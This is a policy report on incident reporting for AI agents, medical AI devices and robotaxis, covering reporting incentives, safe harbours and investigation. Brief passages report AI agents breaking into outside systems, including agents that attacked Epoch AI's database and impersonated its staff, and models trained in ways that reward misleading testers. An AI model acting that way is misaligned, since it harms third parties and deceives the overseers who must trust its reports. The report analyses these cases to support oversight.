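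A law firm that Cruise hired interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In a summary of the review, Cruise reported that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the spoken briefings. Smith notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. The finding does not cover the written report, which was the basis of the criminal charge.

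The written report mattered because NHTSA had specified what it must contain. Without that requirement, Cruise could have argued that it had described the crash itself accurately and that nobody had asked what happened afterward. NHTSA also needed evidence beyond the company's own account, and says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise.

Some commenters have asked NHTSA to require independent verification of crash reports. The agency refused, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, press coverage and complaints. The Cruise case only partly supports this argument. NHTSA caught the omission, but the crash was notorious and the agency was already examining it closely. It cannot watch the video of all the roughly 9,000 crashes it expects to hear about each year.

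Cruise's settlement also required it to report its miles driven, fleet size and traffic violations. NHTSA evidently considered these figures practical to collect from a robotaxi company, although it does not ask for them under the general order.

### How reports on medical devices reach the FDA

The FDA keeps reports of medical device problems in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, and doctors can report voluntarily.

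A medical device manufacturer must report a death or serious injury to which its device may have contributed. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the rules cover some near misses. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, but only five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

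Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well mandatory reporting works for AI devices. Their dataset covers 823 devices and contains 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One was a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and the other was DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device and the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

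The reports lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients.

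Some labels were also wrong. MAUDE classed two events as deaths, but neither report indicated that the device was responsible. In another case, a heart test wrongly gave a patient the all-clear. The report counted this as an injury from the device, although the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the right people. Ranking devices by number of reports would have put it near the bottom, despite the danger.

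### Faults that no single report can show

Better forms would fix some of these problems, but Babic and colleagues found a deeper one: some errors are visible only across many patients. Suppose an AI device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This isn't necessarily a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, and a doctor who sees just one of those patients would have no reason to file a report.

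The same applies to drift, when a device becomes less accurate because its patients or their illnesses change over time. A device can also perform well on average but badly for one group. Babic and colleagues give the example of software for detecting skin cancer that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. The software therefore raises more false alarms for paler patients, but each one looks like an ordinary mistake.

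Doctors may also ignore a tool that doesn't help them. Nobody would report this as a malfunction, so the FDA would not learn that the tool was useless.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use, and that they check performance across groups of patients. They also suggest a label, like the nutrition label on food, stating which patients the developer tested the device on. A hospital could learn from the label that its own patients are different, but not that the device had begun to fail.

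### Do the reports predict recalls?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. They checked whether each device had problem reports in MAUDE or in the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries.

| Where problems appeared | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
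|---|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 3% |

Devices with reports in MAUDE alone were about six times as likely to be recalled as devices with no reports anywhere, so the reports are informative. But about two thirds of the recalled devices (29 of 43) had no matching report in MAUDE.

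The figures don't show how often a report gave advance warning of a recall, because Ren and colleagues counted every report up to August 2024, including any that followed the recall. European notices announce corrective action, so they partly record the same decisions as recalls. The numbers are also small. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with only European notices had about four times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was 1 to 13 times.

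*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may have been safer, or their errors may have been harder to notice.

Researchers can now analyse the reports' written descriptions on a large scale, which Babic and colleagues thought was not yet feasible. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to do this for all 1,841 reports on AI devices up to July 2025. A language model still can't supply information that the reports leave out, and the shortest report was four words long.

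### What carries over to chatbots and agents

The crash order's 30-second rule would be useful for AI agents. Under that rule, a car company reports a serious crash because the system was on, and NHTSA investigates the cause afterwards. A similar rule could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's computers without permission. Like a crash, such a break-in has a time, a place and usually a log. The developer would not first have to establish whether the agent had deceived anyone or raised the risk of a catastrophe. Those questions left lawyers unsure whether California's law covered the attack on Hugging Face.

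The order also offers a way to divide responsibility. The developer of an agent may not know about a limit its customer set, as in the earlier example of the wholesaler's payments. If the law made both companies responsible for making sure that one of them reported, the customer could not assume that the developer would do it.

The 30-second rule would not work for most harm from chatbots. Suppose a chatbot wrongly advises someone to stop taking a medicine, and the person falls ill three weeks later. The patient may not connect the illness to the chatbot, the hospital may not ask, and the developer has only a conversation that ended before the illness began. A rule that covered every illness after recent chatbot use would produce far too many reports. If a fifth of adults used a chatbot in a given week, about a fifth of adult hospital admissions would have to be reported even if chatbots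 did no harm.

Regular statistics would suit this kind of harm better than reports of single events. The benefits agency, for example, confirmed its assistant's problem with second-language claims only by comparing groups. To find such faults, a regulator would need error rates for each group and each version of the model, and the number of people who used it.

A regulator of AI would also find it harder to check what companies report. A crash leaves a damaged car, witnesses and often a police report, so NHTSA can look for crashes that a company failed to report. NHTSA asked Cruise for the video because it already knew about the crash. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice in private, the developer may hold the only record, and the regulator would have no reason to ask for it.

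## What makes companies report candidly, and who should see the reports?

When an AI developer holds the only record of an incident, nobody else will learn of it unless the company decides to report. A report takes staff time and can lead to fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, while silence may cost nothing. A company that considers only money will report when:

*cost of reporting < chance of being found out × penalty for silence*

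In an invented example, reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out and it loses $30 million in fines, damages and business. The expected cost of silence is $6 million (20% × $30 million), which is less than the cost of reporting, so the company has a financial incentive to stay silent.

A government can encourage companies to report candidly by limiting the legal consequences of reporting through a safe harbour, by raising the penalty for concealing incidents, or by making concealed incidents more likely to be discovered.

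| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $6 million | Silence |
| Safe harbour halves the cost of reporting | $5 million | $6 million | Report |
| Penalty doubles to $60 million | $10 million | $12 million | Report |
| Chance of discovery doubles to 40% | $10 million | $12 million | Report |

Smaller changes may have no effect. If a safe harbour saved the company $3 million, reporting would still cost $7 million, more than staying silent. A higher penalty alone would work only if it exceeded $50 million, and better detection alone only if it caught more than a third of silent companies.

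As a side effect, the safe harbour gives the company slightly less reason to prevent incidents, because it lowers the average cost of an incident to the company from $6 million to $5 million. The other two changes raise that cost to $10 million, which gives the company more reason to prevent incidents.

### Fines and detection in practice

If an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, California's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of not reporting it. With the same chance of discovery, the EU's maximum fine for developers of the most capable models, 3% of turnover, would add €60 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. In California, lawsuits and lost customers may therefore matter much more than the fine.

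Discovery is also uncertain there. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so it expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. When the incident is a break-in at another company, the victim may at least speak up, as Hugging Face did.

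A case from October 2026 suggests that organisations may report more candidly when they expect someone else to publish an account of the same incident. Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that did not exist, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day, although no regulator required them to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this openness to each side's certainty that the other would publish, but accepts that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

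The calculation assumes that the company knows about the incident. A higher penalty for silence could give it a reason not to look for incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear lawyers will use them in court. A company can also file a report that leaves out the worst part, as Cruise did. To encourage candour, a penalty has to cover omissions as well as silence, and somebody has to be able to check the report against the logs.

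Competition can also discourage candor, because a company that reports alone can look more dangerous than rivals that stay silent. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good official statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible. Requiring every company to report would reduce this disadvantage. Within a company, an engineer may want to share a fault so that others can avoid it, while a lawyer may worry that the report will become evidence in a lawsuit. According to the founder's note on the AI Incident Database website, progress on safety data is likely to stall unless legal and engineering departments work together more closely.

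### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI published a set of reforms in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it
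5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours that reward early, candid reports
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

Several of these recommendations would change companies' incentive to report. Tracing agents would make incidents harder to hide, because a victim could find out whose agent had broken in. Preserving data would make misleading reports easier to expose, and a safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting candidly. The first two recommendations would extend the duty to report to more events, which would also create more work.

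### Seven design dimensions

Wei and Heim describe the choices behind any reporting system along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to NASA's aviation reporting system and California's law.

| Dimension | Options | NASA's system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Learning | Evidence for policy, backed by fines |
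| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers and the public to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Mainly safety |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
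| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, and a database without names | An anonymised annual summary, and possible fines |

A hazard is a dangerous condition in the system itself, and a situation arises when that condition occurs in circumstances where it could cause harm. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows who sent the report. Anonymous reporting hides the sender's identity even from the recipient, which protects people who fear reprisals but makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible.

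The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes freely, and they are less likely to do so if the recipient can fine them. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, so a government that wants both may need two systems. They also found that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad.

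The lessons come from nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. One lesson is to collect reports from several kinds of people. By one estimate, US aviation reporting captures 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

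The first company to hear about a problem with an AI system may not be its developer. In a European Commission poll about faulty products, 81% of consumers who reported a problem went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Wei and Heim suggest that developers and the companies selling services built on their models may both need reporting channels, which China already requires.

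These case studies show which designs other industries chose, and sometimes how people responded. Wei and Heim did not weigh the drawbacks of AI incident reporting against its benefits, and they accept that other measures might achieve the same goals better.

### Mandatory or voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that companies will say more when they don't fear the recipient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, makes this case in its 2026 issue brief on information sharing and incident reporting. It accepts a role for formal incident reports but wants a separate, voluntary exchange of early warnings, because companies would share less if sharing a warning with other companies could trigger a legal duty to report it.

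Voluntary reporting also had support outside the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) backed a federal hub for voluntary reports, which would inform policy without burdening useful applications of AI.

The US railways show how a voluntary system can fail. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model and even chose NASA to run its own system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI, because developers compete fiercely and already withhold information about their models. Aviation also has strong unions, which help run some of its reporting programmes.

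A legal duty to report covers companies that would never report voluntarily. One analysis estimated that manufacturers' mandatory reports made up 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. But companies can interpret such a duty narrowly. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

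Mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together. In 2024, CSET proposed a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under common standards. For instance, a developer would have to report an agent's break-in at another company, but could choose whether to share an attempt that its sandbox had stopped. A hybrid still leaves open which incidents developers must report.

### Immunity or full liability?

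Fear of legal consequences is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare staff, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. The survey did not measure actual reporting.

Full liability also has prominent supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). If a company can escape liability by reporting, the people it harmed may have to bear the loss. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the administration's support for using liability to enforce AI safety and expects conflict over who should pay.

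A narrow safe harbour could answer part of this objection. Suppose the $10 million cost of reporting consists of a $5 million fine, $3 million in compensation and $2 million in staff time and lost business. If the government waives only the fine, reporting costs $5 million, less than the $6 million expected cost of silence. The victims then receive their $3 million, whereas they would have had only a 20% chance of learning whom to sue if the company had stayed silent. This works only if the fine is a large part of the cost, and it would be unjust to waive the fine for a company that had caused the harm deliberately. Aviation's immunity rule excludes deliberate violations for a similar reason.

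Immunity matters less to a company that already faces little liability. Fischer and Presta argue that developers mostly bear no legal responsibility when their agents break out and hack. The main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. In such cases, reporting may harm the company mostly through embarrassment, which a safe harbour cannot prevent.

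The US government has used both threats and liability relief. In October 2026, its AI task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. In December, Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, described a memo that tells agencies to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability. These policies may be compatible, because the threat concerned developers' own models, whereas the task force's November discussions covered ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

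*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests a different approach, in which developers pay a deposit upfront and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. In the earlier example, a $25 million deposit would bring the total penalty for silence to $55 million. At a 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence would be $11 million, just enough to make reporting cheaper. But a deposit of that size could keep small developers out.

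### Serious harm only, or near misses too?

Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties would make serious reports hard to find among false alarms and minor anomalies. It also warns that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare their reports. It would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary and base mandatory reporting on specific thresholds or kinds of harm, set with the help of the companies that have to report.

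The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes a related criticism of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. Terms such as "loss of control" have no agreed measure, and the proposal attaches legal consequences to "severe risk" without defining it. The institute compares this with CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of what companies must report four years after it passed. If experts can't agree on what counts as losing control of an AI system, they will find it even harder to agree on what counts as nearly losing control.

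The objection about definitions is stronger than the one about volume. If developers had 20 reportable harms a year in total, and 300 near misses for each harm, they would file 6,000 near-miss reports a year, fewer than NASA's aviation reporting system receives in a month. If each report took two hours, as the US road safety regulator estimates for a car crash, the whole industry would need about seven full-time staff to write them. But the volume also depends on the definition, and could be far higher if the duty covered every blocked action by every agent.

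A list of specific events would limit both problems, as it would with California's wider definition. A government could also accept short monthly summaries of less serious cases. Wei and Heim report broad agreement among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, so a mandatory system would probably need a safe harbour.

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends starting small. It argues that a reporting system does not necessarily require a new agency or much new spending, since governments can build it in stages and with partners. To people who oppose regulation, it argues that evidence from reports would let policymakers write rules only where real gaps exist. However, a system that initially covers only a few kinds of harm will miss the others.

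The Forum also wants deadlines that allow time for analysis, because a company that has to explain a failure within days may guess wrong. Wei and Heim propose that the company file a short first notice and complete it later, which the EU's rules already allow.

### Who should see a report?

The study of press releases about unsafe workplaces suggested that publicity can improve behaviour. Publicity also helps customers avoid products they would not otherwise know were dangerous. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects out of public view. California's anonymised annual summary has a similar weakness, because customers won't be able to tell which company had the incidents.

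Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a full report might contain instructions for an attack, a customer's emails or details of how a model works. But Wei and Heim point out that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, so a company that waits for a complete fix might never publish. A fixed deadline for publishing would prevent this, but it could expose a weakness that can still be exploited.

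Companies can make part of a report public and restrict the rest. NIST, NSA and CISA treat telling affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate practices, and each audience needs different information.

| Audience | What it needs | What the company could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The person or organisation affected | An immediate warning, what happened, and how to limit the damage | How the model works |
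| A government authority | A full account, and the logs on request | Very little, if the authority protects the material |
| Other developers | The technical cause and the fix | Customers' names and commercial plans |
| The public | The company, the system, the harm and the response | Personal data and working attack instructions |

The Philadelphia police, for example, needed to know quickly that a tip was false, but not how Anthropic had trained the model.

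The Forum's arrangement for sharing jailbreaks is based on a March 2025 agreement that also covers other vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, and the Forum has added legal protections for intellectual property and against breaches of competition law. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) found that details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The Forum's brief names only six participating companies, although the Forum plans to invite other developers and explore sharing with governments. Meanwhile, developers outside the group could repeat mistakes that all six companies already know about.

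### Who should investigate?

The company involved in an incident has the engineers, the logs and the most urgent reason to stop the damage. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the testing failures at AI labs came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards that are several years old could have prevented. If that is right, a competent security team could find many of the causes without an outside commission. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system.

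A company is less well placed to investigate its own managers. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue, and the outsiders the company invited had no mandate to examine that decision. State laws do little to help. They require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

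Wei and Heim describe the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, as a possible model. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in investigations, and companies have a reason to cooperate because they gain access to the findings. An AI version would need people with rare skills, secure access to valuable AI models and money to pay for both. GovAI limits its proposal to sufficiently serious cases, which would keep the cost down, but somebody other than the developer would have to decide which cases qualify.

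Independent investigators may also struggle to trust the AI system's account. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning can reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Records from outside the model, such as a victim's server logs, are therefore especially valuable.

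Checking also matters when there has been no major accident. The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), supports letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. It regards California's early decisions on how to sort incident information by urgency as a foundation for managing AI risk in later years, and says the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as part of a "trust but verify" approach, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify anything.

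### Beyond the largest developers

Frontier laws apply to companies mainly based on the computing power used to train their models. Matias and Zhang argue that computing power is a poor guide to the risk from agents, which depends more on how independently they act, where people deploy them and which tools they can use. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who demonstrated in June 2026 that openly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

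The developer of such a model cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so it may have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. This would also help in the earlier example of the wholesaler's payments, where the customer saw the incident and the developer did not.

A wider reporting duty would cover companies with no legal department. If compliance cost every company $100,000 a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $500,000 would spend a fifth of its revenue on it. Overlapping rules add to the burden. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, and some of these overlap.

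Matias and Zhang believe that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose shared infrastructure to make reporting less burdensome. One precedent is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of accident through a single contact point and passes each to the right agency. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, California's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own. This could also reduce duplication, but no such general federal standard exists yet.

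### Which disagreements could data settle?

Some of these disputes are about facts and could be tested. If one state required near-miss reports for a year, it could count how many arrived, how long they took to write and how many led to a fix. That would test the Forum's prediction that serious cases would get lost. A state could also compare reporting before and after a trial of safe harbours, but this would need an independent check of some companies' logs, since a rise in reports might reflect more incidents rather than more candour. The same kind of check could show whether companies report less once an authority starts naming them.

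Other disputes are about who should bear a burden, which data cannot settle. Even if immunity doubled the number of reports, people could still disagree about whether victims should give up part of their claims in exchange. Measuring the burden on small firms would not determine whether they, their customers or taxpayers should pay for it. Publishing a weakness before it is fully fixed raises the same kind of dispute, because it puts some people at risk of attack so that others can protect themselves.
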